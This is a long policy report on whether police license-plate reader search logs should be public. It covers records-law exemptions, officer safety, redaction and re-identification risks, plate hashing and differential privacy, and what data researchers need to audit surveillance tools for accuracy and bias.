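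The best argument for withholding logs to protect police methods is that a log could reveal unusual searches. If smugglers learned from one that local police relied on Flock's convoy search, which looks for vehicles traveling together, they could drive farther apart. A log could also show how far back officers usually look, or which towns' cameras they can't access.

Federal courts have sometimes been generous to agencies on this point. In *Blackwell v. FBI* (2011), an appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the FBI withhold details of how it gathered and organized data in reports from ChoicePoint, a commercial data broker. That court requires agencies only to explain logically how a release might help someone break the law. The FBI could probably use this decision to withhold at least the search filters in its own logs.

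Courts are less willing to protect a technique that the public already knows about. Most drivers could guess that police look up the plates of stolen cars, and Flock advertises its other search tools. A thief would learn very little from Marsh's invented search for a stolen car.

In Massachusetts, the State Police said the logs would reveal investigative patterns, enforcement priorities and the system's limits. Goldenberg found that they gave no factual basis for this. The police also cited an Indiana case about election security to argue that an untrained reader might miss the danger. But the Indiana court ruled against the state in that case, because an agency must "demonstrate, not just state" that its records are more dangerous than they look.

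### Officer safety and the advice to stay vague

In December 2025, police began warning each other about HaveIBeenFlocked. Van Pelt, who writes for the site, says the advice to keep search reasons vague came from FBI agents in Atlanta. The original document, Houston HIDTA's *Law Enforcement Flock Information Published* (2025), is a bulletin from an intelligence center near Houston that is part of a federal program against drug trafficking. The center includes members of the FBI and ICE, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*.

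The bulletin advises departments to:

- make the reason for a search "as vague as permissible", for example "Investigation"
- limit searches to their own network or a defined area
- stop sharing with states or agencies that release their logs
- have lawyers check that sensitive information is redacted before release

The FBI's *Flock Data beiing Published* (2025), an email from a supervisor on a gang squad in Atlanta, forwarded the bulletin on December 11. The supervisor repeated the bulletin's warning about officer safety but not its advice on vague reasons. By forwarding the bulletin, the FBI still helped to spread that advice, which the Houston center had written.

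The first recommendation does more damage than redaction would, because a supervisor can still read the original when a clerk masks the reason in a public copy. If the officer types only "Investigation", the log never contains the real reason, so even a supervisor trying to catch an officer who is stalking someone can't find it there.

The center worries that suspects could identify the officers investigating them and retaliate against those officers or their informants. It adds that the site shows officers' work schedules, which a reader could roughly infer from the times of their searches. The danger is plausible for an officer on a narcotics task force. But 404 Media points out that the bulletin gives no evidence of retaliation, and replacing each name with a code would remove most of the risk.

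The Massachusetts ruling doesn't settle this objection. The ACLU had asked who ran the searches, and Goldenberg didn't exempt the officers' names. But the State Police had mainly argued that releasing user names would hurt investigations, not that it would put officers in danger.

### Criminal justice information

The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy restricts who may see data from the bureau's criminal databases, and states have their own laws on criminal records. A log entry can contain such data, for example if an officer copies the details of a warrant into the reason field. A department that released the entry might break the law and could lose its access to the FBI's databases.

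This is a good reason to remove those details, but police sometimes apply it to the whole log. HaveIBeenFlocked replies that if the logs were restricted, Flock and the thousands of agencies on its national network couldn't see them without prior approval and a specific need. That goes a little too far, because the FBI's policy lets approved vendors and other police agencies handle restricted data. A better answer is that most entries contain only what an officer typed into Flock's software, and typing "stolen vehicle" there doesn't make the entry an FBI record.

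In Massachusetts, the State Police and Boston's police made a similar claim when they refused to give The Boston Globe booking photographs and incident reports from the arrests of officers. They called the documents protected criminal records, but the state's highest court ruled for the newspaper in 2020, as summarized in Justia's *Boston Globe Media Partners, LLC v. Department of Criminal Justice Information Services*.

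Another 2020 decision shows how a court might release only part of a log. The Globe wanted data on every case that the state's 11 district attorneys were tracking. The court ordered them to release 22 of the 23 categories but withhold the docket number, which a reader could have used to look up the defendant, according to Justia's *Attorney General v. District Attorney for Plymouth District*. A court that followed this example might withhold the case number from a Flock log, since it is the closest equivalent, but it is also the most useful field for checking a search. The court would have less reason to withhold a police case number, because the public usually can't look one up in an index.

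Flock staff have suggested hiding logs for a reason that no exemption covers. Emails that van Pelt published include a form email telling a California police department that it might want to hide the search audit on its public web page if its officers didn't consistently use case numbers. In a later email, a Flock employee told the department's chief that the FBI's policy requires officers to give a case number.

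### Personnel files in Little Rock

Some logs become evidence against an officer, and then laws on personnel files may apply. In Little Rock, where an audit of 28 searches for an ex-girlfriend's plates cost an officer the job, the Arkansas Freedom of Information Act determines what the city can withhold. The act treats records that an employer creates to evaluate an employee as job performance records, and these generally include the file of an internal investigation. The public can see them only if all of these conditions hold:

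- The employer has suspended or fired the employee, and that decision is final.
- The records formed a basis for the decision.
- There is a compelling public interest in releasing them.

Little Rock could therefore keep the fired officer's file closed while an appeal was possible. Once the appeal was over or the time to file one had passed, the city would probably have to release the file, because the public has an obvious interest in an officer who used a police database to follow an ex-girlfriend. If the city had only reprimanded the officer, or had decided the searches were proper, it could have kept the file closed permanently.

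There is a sensible reason for this rule, since an officer may be innocent and a published accusation is hard to undo. But the public can't check whether a department was too lenient, because residents can see the files of officers the city punished heavily but not of those it excused.

The search log itself should be easier to get. Flock's software records every search by every officer, but not to evaluate them. The original log shouldn't become a job performance record just because an auditor later reads some entries or copies them into a personnel file. A city could still argue otherwise, or claim that the entries belong to a criminal investigation it hasn't yet made public.

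Massachusetts chose a more open rule in 2020, when lawmakers barred agencies from using the state's privacy exemption to withhold records of police misconduct investigations. The State Police tried to withhold their plate reader logs under a different personnel exemption, but they never claimed that the logs were useful for employment decisions.

### Millions of rows

Police also object to the work of releasing logs. A clerk who spent five seconds on each of the 3.3 million rows in Woodburn's network audit would need about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. That would be an unreasonable demand on a small town.

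The clerk can redact the log without reading every row, though. Deleting or masking a column of plates takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The free-text reasons are harder to redact because an officer may have typed a name, but the clerk can sort them and read each distinct reason once. A department could also release the other columns first and the reasons later. Springfield's police handed over logs of more than 9 million searches within two months.

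States differ on whether an agency can refuse a request because it is too burdensome. The Massachusetts State Police conceded that the number of records doesn't exempt them from disclosure. Kentucky lets an agency refuse an unreasonably burdensome request, but the agency has to prove the burden by clear and convincing evidence. The Kentucky Attorney General's *26-ORD-034* (2026) describes a dispute over Flock records in which a metro government relied on earlier decisions about agencies that would have had to overhaul a system for each request. That comparison seems weak for an audit log, because Flock's customers can download the log as a spreadsheet.

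Flock's guide for police suggests charging fees and negotiating with the requester to release logs for a shorter period. A shorter period can be a sensible start, since a month of searches is enough to see which agencies have access, but it is much less useful for finding a stalker who searches every few weeks. Fees are fair if they cover real work, but a high fee could make a resident drop the request, which would have the same effect as a refusal.

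Some departments add to the work themselves. Van Pelt reports that an Arizona agency printed its spreadsheets and scanned the pages. Another agency delivered its log on paper. Anyone who wants to count the searches then has to turn the pages back into a spreadsheet.

### What a delay would solve

Several of these objections weaken with time. Once the police have arrested a car thief, the thief gains nothing from learning that an officer searched for the car. An officer's shifts from last spring are also of little use to someone planning an attack. An agency could address these harms by delaying the log's release instead of withholding it permanently.

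Delaying the release of logs doesn't protect a technique that police will still be using in five years. It also doesn't protect private people, because a woman whom an officer stalked may never want strangers to read about it. Personal details should be redacted, and an agency should keep a technique secret only if it can show what criminals would gain by knowing it.

Goldenberg's approach is to withhold individual entries while the related case is open. This works for a department's own searches, because a clerk can look up the case number, but it works badly for a network audit. Woodburn's police, for example, would have to ask 4,734 agencies which of their cases were still open.

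A fixed delay would be simpler. A state could require agencies to release every entry after six months, unless the agency that ran the search asked to withhold it and gave a reason. Woodburn would then have to consider only those requests. A police chief in Georgia searched for Marci Bakely over about 13 months. Under this rule, she could have found the first searches roughly seven months before the last ones.

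However, the delay also keeps recent searches out of public debate. Springfield's city council was due to discuss a ban on Flock's readers on November 17, 2026. With a six-month delay, it would have had no entries after the middle of May, and would have missed a July search that named ICE's deportation branch. An agency could avoid some of this by immediately publishing monthly totals with the names of the agencies that searched.

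Existing delays are probably shorter. The Houston bulletin says that on December 8, 2025, the newest confirmed data on HaveIBeenFlocked dated from late October. That delay might be long enough to outlast a routine car theft investigation, but not a long drug investigation.

### When lawmakers write the rule

Judges have to fit search logs into exemptions that lawmakers wrote for other records, which is why Goldenberg had to compare a log with a blueprint. A legislature can instead decide in advance whether each field in a log is public, as in Washington's 2026 law and the ACLU's model bill. The ACLU of Georgia points out that logs could show whether police scan plates mainly in Black neighborhoods, which is a reason to release the locations as well as the searches.

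A specific law can also remove the need to prove any harm. In Massachusetts, the State Police lost because they couldn't show that release was likely to endanger anyone. Police in Virginia need to show only that the record is an audit log. A law can protect particular fields in a record in the same way. In a 2020 ruling, the Texas Attorney General told a city that it had to withhold all license plate numbers and the states that issued them.

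Lawmakers can also exempt records while a request for them is pending, as Washington's did with Flock images during the dispute over Stanwood's and Sedro-Woolley's cameras. The state's Supreme Court has held, according to MRSC, that filing a request doesn't create a vested right to the records, so a new exemption can defeat a request made years earlier.

The US Constitution gives requesters little protection against such refusals. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a constitutional right to all the information that freedom of information laws provide. California's constitution protects requesters more, because it requires lawmakers to justify new limits on access and courts to read those limits narrowly.

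Lawmakers can use the same power to require disclosure. Oregon's legislature has already decided which fields police must include in their monthly published audits, so police can't withhold the audits by arguing that a terrorist might read them. Massachusetts still has no such law, so Springfield's police could refuse the next request for their logs, and the ACLU might have to go to court again.

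## Whom could released logs harm, and can redaction protect them?

A search log connects people with police investigations, but it doesn't show where they drove. The site HaveIBeenFlocked lists what officers typed into Flock's search box. The ACLU, which objects to the site, instead describes it as a place to look up records of drivers' "comings and goings". The surveillance data that officers search is more dangerous to release. In 2012, a Minneapolis newspaper got 41 sightings of the mayor's car from the police and mapped them online, according to the blog Privacy SOS.

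A log can still harm people, mostly those who don't know they were searched for. Police look up many drivers they never charge. If a released entry pairs someone's plate with "homicide" or "drug trafficking", a neighbor or employer who finds it won't see that detectives cleared the driver the next day. The suspicion may also have been slight. Van Pelt found that one user pulled a 30-day history because someone was "'suspicious' per a karen".

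The logs also include crime victims and witnesses. In the invented Marsh entry, the owner of ABC1234 had only reported a stolen car. Someone who has left an abusive partner may be harmed the most. The partner probably knows the plate, and an entry marked "welfare check" could reveal that the victim has gone to the police and which department is helping. For the woman in Johnson County, Texas, an entry with her plate would have linked her to the words "had an abortion".

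Plate numbers in released logs can also alert suspects in open cases, and names can expose officers. If the retaliation that the Houston HIDTA bulletin warns about happens, an informant is probably in more danger than an officer, and informants cannot control what police type about them.

### One clerk, thousands of departments

In January 2026, 404 Media reported that at least four police departments had recently released Flock logs without redacting anything. The website HaveIBeenFlocked had combined such files into a database of more than 2.3 million plates. One file the reporters obtained listed over 700,000 searches by hundreds of agencies from June 2025 alone, with plates, officers' names and stated reasons. By October 2026, the site's front page listed 4,686,527 plates in 243,098,172 searches, though its search totals include some duplicates.

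Most departments redact plates before releasing a log. This doesn't help much, because any agency with a copy of a search may receive a records request, and a single failure to redact exposes the plate. Suppose 1,000 of the agencies in Marsh's search receive requests, and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of redacting the plate properly. The chance that all 1,000 succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

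The Houston center traced the published data to agencies in six states other than Texas. Clerks in states such as Washington and Illinois had released records of Texas officers' searches. The center's advice to search only nearby cameras would protect people without weakening oversight, because a narrower search creates fewer copies of the search record and intrudes on fewer drivers.

Flock closed this route for new exports when it removed names and plates from the network audit, but it can't recall the old files.

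Redacted text can also remain readable. In Alameda, California, the police department published an audit memo with black bars over officers' names and searches, but readers could select and copy the text underneath, according to The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026). Deleting the text instead of covering it prevents this.

Keeping logs from the public doesn't make them safe either. 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* reports that the reasons police gave for searches, and some license plates, appeared in ordinary search engines without any records release.

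### What officers typed into the boxes

Officers often include Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses in the reason they enter for a search, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Responsible Transparency*. The site uses software to find and remove these details by looking for common patterns and names, but by the site's own account, the software misses some.

Van Pelt reproduces a Houston entry in which an officer typed a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history. Flock sent the entry to more than 3,000 agencies. The released copy hid the license plate, but this gave almost no protection because the name was in the next column.

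Van Pelt's *157 Pages of Evidence, 200 Jurisdictions, Zero Oversight* reports the worst case, in which a forest preserve police officer in DuPage County, Illinois, pasted an entire murder file into the reason field, including details about anonymous informants and about people the police didn't suspect of anything. Flock's software copied the file into the logs of 200 agencies, and at least one of them released it. The file had been online for six months by the time van Pelt wrote about it.

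HaveIBeenFlocked offers a redacted copy of that file for download, which goes further than oversight requires. Readers needed to know that the software had accepted 157 pages as a "reason", but not to read them. Even with names redacted, someone who knows the people involved may recognize an informant.

A warning beside the text box might have prevented some of this. Flock's newer menu of offenses at least reduces officers' need to type.

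### The case for publishing anyway

HaveIBeenFlocked shows an identifier in place of each license plate in its results. But anyone can type in a plate and see which officers searched for it, so the identifiers protect only people whose plates the user doesn't know.

Van Pelt, in *Sunlight for the Surveillers*, defends this partly as a matter of consistency. He argues that Flock can photograph plates without a warrant because the law treats them as unprotected, so the police can't also claim that plates are too sensitive to release. In a later essay, he sums this up as "Ban neither or both". The argument works against an agency that calls the plate number itself secret. It works less well for a log entry, because the entry also records that the police were interested in the driver and may give a reason, such as "homicide", that the plate alone doesn't reveal. EFF says that many people don't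 want the world to know they are under investigation.

He also argues that the information was already public, which is true of the raw files. But many abusive partners who would not file a records request and open a million-row spreadsheet could type a plate into a search box. The site acknowledges that making the data easier to reach is an ethical choice that some people will disagree with.

Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a website that tells people whether their details appeared in a data breach. He faced a similar choice over Ashley Madison, a dating service for people seeking affairs, and decided not to let anonymous visitors search such sensitive data. HaveIBeenFlocked could do the same if it could check who owns a car, but a car owner can't prove ownership by clicking a link in an email.

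The ACLU would let drivers request the data on their own vehicles from the police. Van Pelt, in *Who Watches the Watchers?*, calls this shortsighted, because about 6,000 agencies hold the data and a driver can't send each of them a request every month. He also asks whether drivers should have to send Flock a copy of their ID. Both are good objections to making drivers ask each agency separately. They matter less if a single public body answers the requests, such as a state's motor vehicle department, which already knows who owns each car.

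### What each field exposes

A clerk who deletes whole columns usually removes more information than is needed to prevent harm. The table lists each field in Marsh's entry and a way to release it that would keep most of its value for oversight.

| Field | Whom it can expose | What outsiders need from it | Less harmful form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | The officer | Whether one person made many searches | The same code for all of an officer's searches |
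| Agency | Members of a small task force | Whom to ask about a search | Unchanged, with task forces listed under a parent agency |
| Search time | The officer, through shift patterns, and the person searched for, through news reports | Whether searches cluster at night or around a protest | The date and a six-hour block |
| Time frame, networks and cameras | Almost nobody | How far the search reached | Unchanged |
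| Plate | The person searched for | Whether an officer kept searching for one car | The same code for all searches of a car |
| Reason | Anyone the officer mentions | What police use the tool for | An offense category, beside the officer's words with personal details removed |
| Case number | People named in the case file | Whether there was a case | A code, and whether anyone confirmed that the case exists |
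| Filters | The owner of an unusual car | How the officer narrowed the search | The kind of filter, such as "bumper sticker" |

Logs should include the officer's own words along with the category, because those words revealed the abortion search and the searches for ICE. If a clerk has to black out part of a reason, readers can still see from the category what kind of search it was.

Codes for officers are useful but easy to undo when departments redact differently. Have I Been Flocked's *Name Resolution Methodology* (2025) explains how the site matched the codes in Flock's transparency portals to names. For Marsh, it would work like this:

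1. Harrow Falls publishes a search by "user 5e1c" at 11:52 p.m. for a stolen vehicle.
2. Another town's log has a Harrow Falls search with the same time and reason, by "J. Mar".
3. The site looks for matching names in public records of police employment. If J. Marsh is the only match, the site gives the match a score of 90 percent. If the department also employs a J. Martin, each of them gets 45 percent.

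Once a reader knows that 5e1c is Marsh, they can attribute every other search under that code to Marsh. The method can also identify the wrong officer, and the site tells readers to confirm a name with the agency before relying on it.

Releasing a less exact time, such as a six-hour block, makes the second step harder. Van Pelt's *Secret Searches* counts, from released logs, 1,907,643 distinct records of searches that covered more than 50,000 cameras in June 2025. That is about 44 a minute, or nearly 16,000 in six hours. But the agency's name narrows the possible matches again. Houston might run hundreds of searches in six hours, but a town like Harrow Falls might run only one, which could still be identified from the rounded time.

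Rounding also has a drawback, because a defendant like Melisa Kyle, in the Oklahoma case, needs the exact time of a query even if the public gets only a block of hours.

### Turning a plate into a code

The obvious way to make a code is to hash the plate, since the same plate always gives the same hash. Nobody can reverse the hash directly, but there are so few possible license plates that someone could hash them all and look for a match.

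A plate such as ABC1234 has three letters and four digits, so there are 26^3 × 10^4, or 175,760,000, possible plates in that format. A computer that tests a billion hashes a second can try them all in under a fifth of a second. One of them will match the hash in the log, and the reader then has the plate. Allowing any seven letters or digits raises the number to about 78 billion, which takes the same computer about 78 seconds.

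The agency can solve this problem by combining each plate with a secret key, a long random number, before hashing it. Without the key, nobody can test guesses. But if someone leaks the key, even five years later, every log released with it becomes readable in a fraction of a second. A public body outside the police could hold the key so that a department can't look up which code belongs to which critic.

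Even with a perfect key, ABC1234 gets the same code each time it appears. The code is used so that a reader can count Marsh's forty searches for a former partner. But anyone who works out which car is behind one of those entries has also identified it in the other thirty-nine.

An agency can limit the damage by changing the key every month, so that each car gets a new code. However, this also splits an officer's searches for one car across several codes, which can hide stalking. The released records of the Braselton police chief include 411 searches for one plate over about 11 months, or about 37 a month. That many would stand out in any single month, while two searches a month for an ex's plate would not. Changing the key yearly would probably help catch more of these officers, but it would also link a year of searches for everyone else.

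### Recognizing a person without the plate

In an invented case, the town of Harrow Falls releases a log row with no plate or name. The row shows a search for a missing person on the evening of October 20 and lists the car as K7. The next morning's newspaper had reported that police were looking for a local teacher who left home the previous evening in a gray Subaru. The town had only one missing person that day, so the row must be the teacher's.

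The reader then looks for K7 elsewhere in the file and finds a search from two weeks earlier with the reason "protective order violation", which the newspaper never mentioned. Rounding the time to a six-hour block, or even a whole day, wouldn't have prevented this.

Identifying people this way works best for searches in small towns or about unusual events, which are also the searches reporters write about. People close to a case can do it without news coverage. The partner who reported the Texas woman would have recognized her in the sheriff's log from the date and the reason alone.

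The danger comes from combining rows. The missing-person row alone adds little to what the newspaper had already printed. Only the repeated vehicle code adds something new, so an agency that wants to publish detailed reasons and exact dates has grounds to leave the vehicle codes out of that file.

### Totals, small counts and random noise

An agency can avoid releasing rows at all and publish totals. A monthly count of searches for each offense would expose almost nobody, but it would bury Marsh's searches among all the other car thefts. A better choice of total can find them. The agency could count how often each officer searched for the same plate and publish a summary like this invented one:

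| Searches by one officer for one plate in the year | Number of officer and plate pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,140 |
| 2 to 9 | 318 |
| 10 to 19 | 14 |
| 20 or more | 1 |

Marsh accounts for the 1 in the last row of the table. Nobody can tell from the table who the officer was or whose car it was, but a city council member can ask the police chief to explain that row. Any police department, including Woodburn's, could produce such a table from its organization audit in minutes.

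Statistical agencies often suppress small counts because a small number can identify a person. If Harrow Falls hid every count below ten, the last row, which is the one that matters, would read "fewer than 10", and readers could not tell whether the count was zero. Harrow Falls would also have to hide a second row, since a reader who knew that the pairs added up to 2,473 could subtract the other three rows and recover the 1.

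Even without suppression, the table would not reveal some officers' misuse. In Menasha, Wisconsin, prosecutors accused an officer of just five unauthorized searches, according to The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* (2026). A court later sentenced the officer for misconduct. In Harrow Falls, five searches for one car would not stand out among the 318 pairs in the second row.

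Differential privacy is a stricter method. The agency adds enough random noise to each total before publishing it that adding or removing one person's records can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. The agency chooses the value of ε (epsilon). With an ε of 0.5, the limit is about 1.65 times.

For a simple count, the noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale is the largest change that one person could make to the count, divided by ε. What this costs depends on what the agency wants to hide:

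- To hide a single search, the largest change is 1 and the scale is 2. The noise then stays within about 6 of the true count 95 percent of the time.
- To hide a car that officers may have searched for up to 40 times, the largest change is 40 and the scale is 80. The noise then stays within about 240.

Woodburn could add noise of 240 to its 3.3 million searches without leaving readers any worse informed. The noise would also barely affect an estimate of how many searches in a state had vague reasons. But if Harrow Falls published each officer's yearly total this way, the noise would hide Marsh's forty extra searches. A better formula wouldn't avoid this, because the method is designed to hide whether any one person, including the former partner, is in the data.

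Further releases also weaken the protection. If the agency published the same total every week with fresh noise, a reader could average the noise away. The agency therefore has to set a total ε and divide it among everything it publishes.

### The pattern that gives a stalker away

Repeated searches for the same plate are the best evidence of stalking in a log, but redaction is meant to keep readers from linking searches by plate. Van Pelt's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* examines the 2,707 searches that HaveIBeenFlocked had for Braselton's police chief, which covered only 42 plates and included 411 searches for one car. With the plates removed, a reader would see only that the chief searched often and gave four stock reasons. Replacing each plate with its own code would keep the repetition visible.

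Such a pattern is only a lead. Van Pelt writes that, in the same records, another Braselton officer's searches raised more red flags than the chief's. Prosecutors charged the chief, but there may be an ordinary explanation for the other officer's searches.

The Milwaukee officer who searched for a romantic partner and the partner's ex gave "investigation" as the reason all 179 times. According to News From The States, that was the most common search reason in Wisconsin, so a reader could not have identified the officer's searches from the reason column alone. FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge sentenced the officer to a year's probation and a $500 fine.

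After looking up a plate on HaveIBeenFlocked, one of the two drivers believed the officer had searched for it more than 100 times. The department's audit found 55 searches, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). Van Pelt attributes the difference to redaction, since the site counts differently redacted copies of one entry as separate searches. Uneven redaction can therefore roughly double the number of searches an officer appears to have made, so police, too, have a reason to want one redaction rule for every department.

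Van Pelt says "the plates are the point", but he also calls the site's identifiers "adequate for identifying patterns of misuse and abuse". If that is right, outsiders can find a stalker without seeing anyone's plate. The real plate number is needed only when drivers want to look up their own cars, and a public body could run that search for them privately.

An agency could reduce the remaining danger by splitting its log into two files. The first would list only an officer code, a vehicle code, the month and the number of searches. The second would list each search's date, reason and reach, in shuffled order and without either code. A reader could find Marsh's forty searches in the first file and the vague or improper reasons in the second. Someone who recognized the missing teacher in the second file would not see the code K7 there, and so could not use it to trace other entries.

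Splitting the log hides which reasons Marsh gave for those forty searches, so a reporter would have to ask the department. Splitting also fails in a department that runs only a handful of searches a month, because a reader could match the two files by elimination. It would be safer there to let an outside auditor read the full log.

Agencies may object that codes and split files are new records, which public records laws usually don't require them to create. EFF wants those laws to treat de-identifying a database as a form of redaction, which agencies do have to carry out.

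## What access do researchers need to test whether a tool works and is fair?

An unredacted audit log can expose an officer who uses a tool to stalk someone, but researchers need outcome data to test whether the tool is accurate. Suppose the Harrow Falls police run 400 facial recognition searches in a year. Even if their log includes the candidates that the software returned, it doesn't record who the person in each picture turned out to be, so researchers can't count the wrong matches from the log alone.

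A search can end in four ways:

| | The tool returns a match | The tool returns nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person is in the database | Correct match | Missed match |
| The person isn't in the database | False match | Correct rejection |

An officer who follows up a match may discover that it is wrong, but when the tool returns nothing, officers rarely find out if the person was in the database.

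The false match rate is the share of people outside the database whom the tool matches with someone in it. To test for bias, a researcher calculates this rate for each group, such as Black and white people, and compares the results.

The false match rate differs from the share of matches that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 1,000 people who aren't in the database walk past a camera and the system wrongly flags 10 of them. It also correctly flags 10 people who are in the database. The false match rate is 1 percent, but half of the 20 matches are wrong. The false match rate matters most to someone walking past, while the share of wrong matches matters most to an officer deciding whether to stop a person.

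### Why 200 searches aren't enough

Suppose a researcher tests a tool on 200 people from each of two groups, none of them in the database. The tool wrongly matches 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second, so the false match rates are 10 and 15 percent. The difference could be due to bias in the tool or to chance.

The standard error measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one test to the next. Here it is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 3.3 percentage points, so the five-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Even if the tool treated both groups equally, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 13 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if it is at least two standard errors.

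With 2,000 people per group and the same rates, the standard error falls to about one percentage point and the gap is about 4.8 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in half a million tests.

A department that searches for 200 people from each group every year would need ten years to collect that much data, and the vendor would probably have replaced the software by then. Researchers therefore need to combine records from many departments, which is difficult when each one keeps them differently. Testing accurate tools requires even more data, because they produce so few false matches to compare.

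### Two simulated audits

Researchers often get data with missing columns, blank entries or added noise. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much this damages an audit. They built two models, audited each with good data, then made the data worse and checked whether the audit gave the same answer.

One model predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using records of 25,835 people. The other used records of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers to predict who had public health insurance. Neither is a surveillance tool, but an auditor would test a police tool for bias in much the same way. The researchers trained each model on 70 percent of the records and kept the rest for the audit. They repeated this with 100 random splits to see how much the results varied.

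For parole, the researchers compared the shares of Black and white people whom the model expected to reoffend. For health insurance, they averaged the racial gaps in how often the model correctly predicted coverage and how often it predicted coverage for someone who had none. Both models showed fairly small gaps, so they also created versions with large ones.

They tested three levels of access, all of which auditors have had to work with in real cases:

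| What the auditor gets | How well the audit worked |
| --- | --- |
| Totals of right and wrong predictions for each group | Well, even with added noise, unless the sample was small and the noise heavy |
| A record for each person, with the model's prediction | Well with enough complete records, badly with small samples or important gaps |
| A record for each person, without the prediction | Similarly, but the auditor needed many more records to rebuild the model first |

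Small samples sometimes made the model look biased against the wrong group. When the true racial gap in the parole predictions was 7 percentage points, this happened in more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and 25 percent of samples of 500. It was much less likely when the model was heavily biased.

Data minimization, which means sharing only the data an analysis needs, did little harm if the organization recorded the model's predictions before removing columns. But results became unreliable when auditors had to run the model themselves on the reduced records. This happened after removing only two or three of the least important columns from the health insurance data, and five to seven from the parole data. When the true gap was large, missing columns made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know which columns the model uses might not notice the problem.

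Blank entries also affected the estimates if they were more common in one group. The researchers deleted 1 percent of the entries in the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group. On average, 72 percent of the estimates then stayed within the range found with the good data. When the auditor also had to rebuild the model, only 25 percent did.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals, rarely led to the wrong conclusion. A sample of 1,000 people needed an ε of about 0.5, while samples above 5,000 could have much stronger protection, with an ε of 0.05. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, was much less reliable. All four programs that the researchers tried understated the racial gaps, and the data from one of them, PrivBayes, suggested that there was no gap even when there was a large one. A police department that released synthetic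 records could unintentionally make a biased tool look fair.

Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organizations routinely publish totals for each group with noise added, and that auditors also get individual records for closer study. This approach is sensible for many police tools, but it may not work for live facial recognition, where false matches are very rare. Even with a privacy parameter (ε) of 0.5, the noise could hide the difference between eight false matches in one group and two in another.

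The simulated auditors also knew each person's race and whether each prediction was right, which outsiders studying the police usually don't know.

### How researchers get police data now

Records requests can give researchers many documents, but they take a lot of work. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, software they had developed for "race-blind charging". California requires prosecutors to make a first decision about charges from a police report without names, skin color or mentions of race, and bc2 uses AI to remove these details. It is a prosecutors' tool rather than a surveillance tool.

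To test software that finds identifying details in assault reports, researchers filed 819 records requests across all 50 states. They usually asked for one day's reports first, then requested more if they got too few. They obtained 4,879 reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states; the other eight states prohibited release. For the main test, they excluded reports that were too short or in which an agency had already hidden identifying details, which left 1,067 reports from 88 jurisdictions, fewer than a quarter of the total. Agencies had good reason to protect the people in those reports, but researchers can't test whether software would find names that have already been removed.

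The remaining reports were enough for a useful test. The researchers found that in 3.3 percent of reports, bc2 missed at least one detail that the law requires it to remove. They also found a weakness in the law, which lets prosecutors see addresses and neighborhoods. Removing locations and additional physical details eliminated 43.1 percent of the remaining clues to the arrested person's race.

Walia and colleagues also asked prosecutors' offices how often the software failed in practice. The offices reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7 percent of cases, roughly a fifth of the rate in the test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers chose reports likely to mention race for the test. But prosecutors could report only the failures they noticed, which would make the software look better than it is.

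Other researchers get data without asking the police. Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues (2026), in *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis*, recorded more than 14 million police radio transmissions from 34 American cities. They searched the transcripts for "ShotSpotter", the best-known gunshot detection system. Officers mentioned it far more often in Detroit, San Francisco and Philadelphia, which had contracts for it, than in Chicago, Los Angeles and Saint Paul, which didn't. Radio mentions can show whether a city uses a tool, but not whether anyone fired a gun. The method also fails where police encrypt their radios.

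Official auditors can get closer to the answer because they can demand the police department's records. In 2021, Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from a 17-month period. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, about 9 percent. The company, now called SoundThinking, has advertised an accuracy of 97 percent, but that figure depends largely on police customers reporting errors.

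Both figures can be correct because officers often can't tell whether an alert was right. A gun may leave no casings on the street, and a firework may leave nothing either. New York City's comptroller, who audits city agencies, reported in 2024 that police had responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings and 47 as unfounded, and couldn't confirm the other 771. The share of false alerts could therefore have been anywhere from 5 to 87 percent. Better access to the same records wouldn't narrow that range. Someone would have to test the microphones, for example by firing blanks at known times and places.

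A partnership with the police can provide more data than a records request, but the police then have a say in what researchers publish. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska et al., 2025) used 1,225 body camera videos that police in Rochester, New York, had released under the state's records law, with faces blurred and private details removed. For the later OmniEye project, Keita and colleagues worked directly with the Rochester police and drew their sample from more than 90,000 recordings. But they worked under "strict guidelines on what may be disclosed" and describe only their sampling method and results. They share the source code only with police and public safety agencies, so an independent researcher can't repeat the test.

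### What London's police publish

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publish more outcome data on facial recognition than any American department discussed so far. Their live system compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of about 18,000 images. For each deployment, the Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the place, date, software setting, watchlist size, estimated number of faces scanned, alerts, false alerts and arrests.

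From January 6 through August 31, 2026, the police ran 240 deployments and scanned about 4 million faces. The system produced 2,372 alerts, of which the police confirmed 13 as false, and they made about 1,230 arrests. Anyone can calculate from these totals that the system wrongly flagged about one face in 300,000 and that about one alert in 180 was false.

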